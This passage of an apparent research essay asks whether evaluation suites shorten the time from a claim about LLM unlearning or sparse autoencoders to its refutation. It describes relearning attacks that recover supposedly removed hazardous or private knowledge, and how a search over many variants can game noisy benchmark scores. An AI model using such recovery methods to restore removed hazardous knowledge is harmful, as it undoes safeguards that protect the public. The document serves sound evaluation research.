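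Checking what the model knew before unlearning takes much less work. A tester asks the original model every question and keeps those it answers correctly, as SAEBench does in its unlearning measure. This prevents a suite from crediting a method for removing facts the model never knew. It also shrinks the test set, sometimes so much that the result depends on a few questions.

The check can also discard too much. In PrivUn, the original model gave 14.53% of the private details when asked directly, but 60.60% after fine-tuning. Judging by the retrained model, some of that rise came from pattern-learning, but most of it probably didn't. A filter based on direct questions would therefore have thrown out many details that the model had memorised. Testers would do better to fine-tune the original model before checking which details it can produce.

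Tests of general ability are quick to run and catch collapsed models, provided that their results aren't hidden in an average. A minimum level of usefulness works better than an average because a method can't offset a failure with high scores elsewhere. Dorna and colleagues set such a limit by excluding models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness. The choice of test also matters, as RMU's nearly unchanged MMLU score in PrivUn shows. Relearning at a high learning rate can damage a model, and a low score on the forget set then can't show what the weights contained. Testers therefore need to check general ability both before and after the recovery attempt.

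Open-ended questions remove the help a model gets from seeing four options, but the answers have to be graded. Grading by word overlap is crude. Qian and colleagues mention a question about which sport a goalkeeper played, where "soccer" would score zero against the reference answer "association football". They used a language model as the judge instead, which costs more and makes its own mistakes. An unlearned model may also write so badly that it can't express what it knows, in which case an open-ended test understates how much knowledge remains. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting several formats side by side. This takes more work, but it lets a reader see whether an apparent recovery extends beyond picking the right letter.

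## The time from claim to refutation, before and after the suites

A weak claim should be challenged sooner when a relearning test or a comparison with prompting is ready to run. The lag is the time from the first public statement of a claim to the first public test that contradicts it. Two more intervals begin with that test, one ending when someone publishes a reply and the other when researchers change what they do. Each interval needs its own dates because a method can fail a test within weeks and stay in use for years.

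### How long the known cases took

In the table below, a claim is a public statement that a method or measure works, specific enough for someone else to test. A contradiction is a later, separate work with new results that are clearly worse than the claim would lead a reader to expect. It may contradict only part of the claim, and the same person may have written both. Each date is the month when the work first appeared publicly, even if only as a blog post.

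The cases are prominent claims about unlearning and SAEs that later tests contradicted. They are not a random sample, and if we missed an earlier test that contradicted a claim, the lag for that claim would be shorter.

| Claim | Made public | Contrary test | Published | Lag in months | Role of a suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model has forgotten the Harry Potter books | October 2023 | Further evaluations by Lynch and colleagues | February 2024 | 4 | None |
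| RMU removes hazardous knowledge | March 2024 | Relearning by Hu and colleagues | June 2024 | 3 | No suite included recovery |
| SAE latents are useful for steering | May 2024 | AxBench | January 2025 | 8 | The suite was the test |
| SAE probes can beat ordinary ones | 2024 | 113 datasets, by Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | 2 to 13 | None, though the test later joined SAEBench |
| SAEBench's measures track the quality of an SAE | December 2024 | Random controls, then *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | February and May 2026 | 14 and 17 | The suite was the claim |
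| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) makes unlearning hard to reverse | February 2025 | Learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues | February 2026 | 12 | OpenUnlearning had a relearning test, but a separate study found the weakness |
| Matryoshka SAEs are better for erasing chosen concepts | By March 2025 | *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | May 2026 | 14 or more | SAEBench had supported the claim |

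A test contradicted the claim about RMU within three months, before any unlearning suite included a recovery attempt. No suite was needed because Li and colleagues had released their questions and an unlearned model, fine-tuning a model of that size takes little compute, and the claim concerned bioweapons, which gave people a strong reason to check it.

Even the three-month lag depends on what counts as a refutation. The lag is zero if the RMU paper's own disclosure of the weakness in an appendix counts, three months if the first refutation is the partial recovery by Hu and colleagues, and six months if only the stronger evidence from Łucki and colleagues in September 2024 counts.

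*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., Anthropic, 2024) showed that steering Claude 3 Sonnet by raising the value of a latent could change what it wrote, but did not claim that this worked better than prompting. Many readers had hoped it would after seeing such demonstrations. AxBench contradicted that hope without refuting the demonstrations.

The definition matters even more for SAEBench. In January 2025, one month after the suite's release, Heap and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores often failed to separate trained language models from random ones. They tested a kind of measure that SAEBench includes, not the suite itself, but counting their study would cut the lag from 14 months to one. Karvonen and colleagues also reversed one of their own findings about absorption in ReLU SAEs after three months.

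Much of Bussmann and colleagues' evidence that Matryoshka SAEs improve concept erasure came from SCR and TPP, two of SAEBench's measures. The audit weakened the case for those measures but did not find that Matryoshka SAEs were worse.

### Claims that shrank before publication

A suite can also reveal a claim's limits in the same paper that makes the claim, leaving no lag to measure. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tests a new SAE design with about 16,000 latents at two layers and two sparsity levels. On SAEBench's own five-dataset probing task, the new SAEs beat the available baselines in all four settings. On the 113 datasets of sae-probes, the improvement was only marginal. The paper reports both results. If it had used only the smaller task, it could have made a much stronger claim, and someone else would have had to find the problem.

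*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also makes a modest claim, that its new SAEs reconstruct activations better than the SAEs they started from. It explicitly does not claim better interpretability. On eight SAEBench probing tasks, average accuracy was 93.71% for the new design and 93.69% for the old one, and every difference was about as small as the probe's random variation. A probe that can use every latent is a weak test of whether single latents match concepts, but the paper uses it only to check that nothing got worse.

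In a similar case from unlearning, Chen and colleagues proposed a method that intervenes in several layers at once, and reported that fine-tuning still brought back 30.39% of the private details. Their own results showed that the removal was incomplete, so nobody had to publish a separate attack to show it.

These papers would not appear in a table of refutations, because they never made the stronger claims. If suites mainly prevent overstatement, the time from claim to refutation cannot measure their most useful effect.

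### Replies and changes in practice

A reply either disputes the contrary test or tries to fix the fault that the test revealed. The next table gives the earliest reply and the clearest change in practice for each of three contrary tests.

| Contrary test | Reply | Months to reply | Change in practice | Months to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption found in Gemma Scope, September 2024 | Matryoshka SAEs, by March 2025 | 6 or less | Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, December 2025 | 15 |
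| Relearning by Hu and colleagues, June 2024 | Unlearning with SAM, February 2025 | 8 | OpenUnlearning includes relearning, March 2025 | 9 |
| AxBench, January 2025 | Arad and colleagues, May 2025 | 4 | Google DeepMind gives SAE research lower priority, March 2025 | 2 |

The first reply to AxBench came quickly, partly because its concepts and scores were public. Arad and colleagues could start from the same concepts and change how they chose latents. Jørgensen and Hansen replied a year after them, 16 months after AxBench. A suite therefore makes refutations easier to answer as well as to produce, although both replies changed the test enough to leave the dispute open.

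Google DeepMind's decision came before either reply. AxBench was only one of several reasons for it, so the two months do not measure AxBench's influence.

### What Gemma Scope 2 adopted

The absorption case took longest to change practice, but it is the easiest to trace. Google DeepMind released the original Gemma Scope in August 2024, a month before Chanin and colleagues described absorption in it. On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released a successor with SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs trained with the Matryoshka method.

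Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that earlier work had found less absorption with a Matryoshka loss. Writing for a wider audience, Google DeepMind (2025) said the technique helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the first release. A test with a contrary result had thus led to a fix that was used in a major public collection.

SAEBench's part in this is harder to establish. Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAEs with the suite's ready-made ones and used the same data order and training settings, so the suite helped make the case for Matryoshka training. Arthur Conmy, Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda worked on both SAEBench and Gemma Scope 2, so they would have known the scores. But the Gemma Scope 2 announcement does not mention the suite. It cites absorption, which Chanin and colleagues had found before SAEBench existed.

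McDougall and colleagues did not adopt SAEBench for their evaluation. They write that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. They report reconstruction, how often latents activate, and automated interpretability scores, which hardly changed with the SAE's width or sparsity. For each variant at four selected layers, they also provide SAEs trained with extra seeds at one combination of width and sparsity, so other researchers can check whether latents reappear between runs, at least at that setting.

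The same paper lists comparing SAEs with simple baselines on practical tasks as an open problem, and expresses less enthusiasm for research into new SAE designs. Google DeepMind had therefore lowered its priority for SAE research, but nine months later it still published a more comprehensive collection for others to use.

### SAE papers after the audit

Eight papers from June to November 2026 give some idea of how researchers tested SAEs after *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* appeared in May. They are a convenience sample from searches for new work that evaluates SAEs, so the counts below are minimums for these eight papers and not estimates for the field.

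Besides *Shaped SAEs* and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, the sample includes four papers not mentioned earlier. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) examines how well SAEs work after pruning removes half of a language model's weights to save computation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new way to score SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard SAEs with a modified design. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeFOND, an SAE that finds the values of its latents by repeated adjustment instead of a single encoder pass.

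| Paper | Tests | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* | Reconstruction, probing as a check | The SAE it started from |
| *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* | SAEBench measures, including SCR and TPP | The same model before pruning |
| *Shaped SAEs* | SAEBench probing and sae-probes | Other SAEs |
| *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* | Its own framework | 252 SAEs from SAEBench |
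| Vafaii and colleagues | sae-probes, RAVEL, SynthSAEBench | Other SAEs |
| Ghosh and colleagues | All eight SAEBench measures | SAEs trained on more data |
| *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* | Sparse probing, SCR, TPP | Raw activation entries, for probing |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Its own probing tests | Standard SAEs |

At least three of the eight papers used SCR and TPP after the audit had advised against them. It is too early to say that researchers have ignored the advice, because the last of the three came out six months after the audit and some of the experiments may have been under way before May. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* does at least report both measures at seven settings, from 2 to 500 deleted latents, so a reader can see whether a result depends on the number deleted.

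At least two of the papers used sae-probes, and at least two trained SAEs from several seeds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used five seeds for each design and gave 95% intervals for its main probing comparison. It also set the probe's penalty strength by cross-validation, which Chanin gives as one reason for the low noise of sae-probes.

Vafaii and colleagues come closest to following the audit's advice. They used three training seeds for BeFOND and five for the baseline SAEs they trained. With about 524,000 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL, against 0.748 for BatchTopK. On sae-probes with one latent, it scored 0.789, against 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE. Both gaps are well above 0.004, the audit's smallest reliable difference for these measures, though that threshold came from a different SAE. Chanin, who gave the advice, also co-wrote this paper, so it is weak evidence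 that the advice has spread to others.

Simple baselines appear less often. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* puts raw activation entries through the same selection and probing as the latents. Most other comparisons are between SAEs, which is reasonable for a paper about a new training method.

### Recovery tests in unlearning papers

Adoption looks stronger in unlearning. OpenUnlearning added a relearning test nine months after Hu and colleagues published theirs. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues cited Hu's study when they built fine-tuning into PrivUn. They argued that TOFU, MUSE and WMDP cover only attackers who ask questions and read the answers. They also pointed out that an attacker may not need the weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service. Where a company offers such a service, RMU is harder to defend on the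 grounds that it was meant for closed models.

By October 2026, Xiao and colleagues had presented a method designed around relearning, TRIAGE had run one relearning procedure on 11 models, and Open-MMUnlearning had included relearning for models that process images. Because searches for recovery tests turn up papers that contain them, these examples show that some papers run such tests, but not how many ordinary method papers do.

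Nor has the field settled how to report the result. Chen and colleagues found the share of details recovered by fine-tuning unstable, because it depends on which examples the tester uses. They therefore added a "forgetting score":

$$\mathrm{FS} = \log P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is the private detail, $x$ is the question, and the two probabilities come from the model before and after unlearning. If the probability of an e-mail address drops from 0.2 to 0.002, the score is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. This score avoids the noise from fine-tuning, but it can't replace the recovery test because a model that merely suppresses the address can also get a high score.

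### A precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who study the robustness of image classifiers went through a similar change around 2020. They work on adversarial examples, images with changes too small to matter to a person that make a classifier give the wrong answer. A defence should keep the classifier right under every permitted change. Its robust accuracy on $n$ images is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

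where $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $\delta$ the change and $\epsilon$ the largest size allowed. The bracket counts 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an image counts only if no permitted change fools the classifier. Nobody can try every $\delta$. Testers run an attack that searches for a harmful one, and a poor search makes the defence look better than it is.

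In March 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks that have no settings for the user to tune. They tested it on more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points. That October, the public leaderboard RobustBench made AutoAttack its standard test.

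This is good evidence that an easy-to-run shared test can expose many overstated results at once. Yet skilled researchers with access to the models have also broken defences quickly without one, as with RMU. In February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a major conference had accepted but not yet presented, and broke six completely and one partly.

AutoAttack also had foreseeable limits. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) broke thirteen published defences with attacks adapted to each one. It concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen and that such attacks could not be automated. RobustBench accordingly restricted its main leaderboard to defences that AutoAttack could reasonably assess, excluding those that rely on randomness or run an optimisation for each image. It also welcomed results from stronger,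 tailored attacks.

The precedent fits unlearning better than it fits SAEs. One altered image that fools a classifier proves that the defence failed on that image. A recovery test with a proper control is nearly as conclusive, because held-out facts that return must have survived unlearning in some form. A low SCR score is much weaker evidence of failure, since SCR ranked a perfect artificial SAE below 11 imperfect ones. Adding attacks to a recovery suite makes it harder to pass, but adding unreliable measures to an SAE suite may only add noise.

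### How a suite can help and mislead

The best argument for suites is that they reduce the work of disputing a claim. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* could apply its framework to all 252 SAEs in SAEBench without training any. Chanin, a critic of the suite, could audit six measures in one project because they were already in one public library. If each laboratory had kept a private version, someone would have had to collect and reproduce them first. Reviewers can also expect a paper to include a test that takes little work to run.

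But a suite can give a poor measure more authority than it deserves. Chanin warns that researchers build on whichever design scores best, so an unreliable measure can direct later work towards changes that do not help. Ghosh and colleagues call SAEBench the standard benchmark for SAEs, and their review of SAE evaluation does not mention the audit. They found that TPP scores hardly changed with the amount of training data, and so suggested that separating classes needs relatively little extra data. In the audit, TPP with 20 deleted latents averaged only 0.045 on a Gemma SAE. If scores are that low, even a large relative difference looks small, so the result may reflect the limits of TPP more than how much data an SAE needs.

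Repeated testing creates another problem. Under Adam Karvonen and colleagues' announcement of SAEBench, a reader asked whether automated researchers could use the scores to search for better SAEs. Karvonen thought SAE design might be a good early target because the loop is simple: change the loss function, train, evaluate and read off a number.

Suppose someone does this with 100 variants that are all equally good. If the evaluation noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of the 100 scores will on average be about $2.5\sigma$ above the true value $\mu$:

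$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of 100}] \approx \mu + 2.5\,\sigma$$

For TPP with 20 deletions, the audit's figures are $\mu = 0.045$ and $\sigma = 0.016$. The highest-scoring of the 100 SAEs would score about 0.085, nearly double the others' average, without being a better SAE. At Karvonen's estimate of a dollar for six SAEs, training all of them would cost less than $20. With sae-probes, where $\sigma$ is 0.001, the same search would gain only 0.0025.

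Scoring the winner again with new seeds would remove this illusion, but it wouldn't catch a variant that exploits a consistent flaw, such as a measure that doesn't depend on the decoder. Catching that requires a different kind of test, preferably one not used in the search. *Shaped SAEs* uses a larger probing set to check the gains on the smaller one, which is a mild version of this safeguard.

### Why the dates cannot show an effect

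Refutation mostly took less time before the suites than after them, but this is not evidence that suites slow refutation. The early cases include claims that one fine-tuning run could contradict. The later cases concern the validity of whole measures and a method that had already passed some relearning tests. If suites catch the easy failures before publication, the remaining errors will take longer to find, which can raise the average time to refutation.

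Incomplete follow-up has the opposite effect, making the lag look shorter than it is. If half of all false claims are refuted after 3 months and half after 15, the average lag is 9 months. Someone who looks only at claims from the past six months will see only the quick refutations and calculate an average of 3 months, even though refutation has not become faster. BeFOND appeared in October 2026, too recently for the absence of a contrary test to mean anything.

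Suites also tend to appear where doubts already exist. OpenUnlearning added relearning because earlier studies had shown how much unlearned information it could recover. By then, more researchers were looking for such failures, they had better models and code, and they knew what a successful attack looked like. Any of these factors could shorten the time from claim to refutation without a suite.

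A comparison group would help to separate these causes. Let $L$ be the average lag in months for comparable claims, in one topic that gained a suite and a similar topic that did not. The estimated effect is

$$(L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})_{\text{suite}} - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})_{\text{no suite}}$$

If the lag fell from 10 months to 4 for a topic with a suite and from 10 to 5 for a topic without one, the suite would account for one month of the six-month fall. This estimate assumes that the two topics would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which is doubtful because SAE steering and hazardous-knowledge unlearning attract different amounts of attention.

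A sounder study would begin with claims rather than refutations. Researchers could list every new SAE or unlearning method from a fixed period, follow each for perhaps 18 months, and record whether anyone tested it independently and with what result. Claims that no one refuted would stay in the data. Some of them will be true, and a true claim that several people have tried and failed to refute should not count as a slow refutation.
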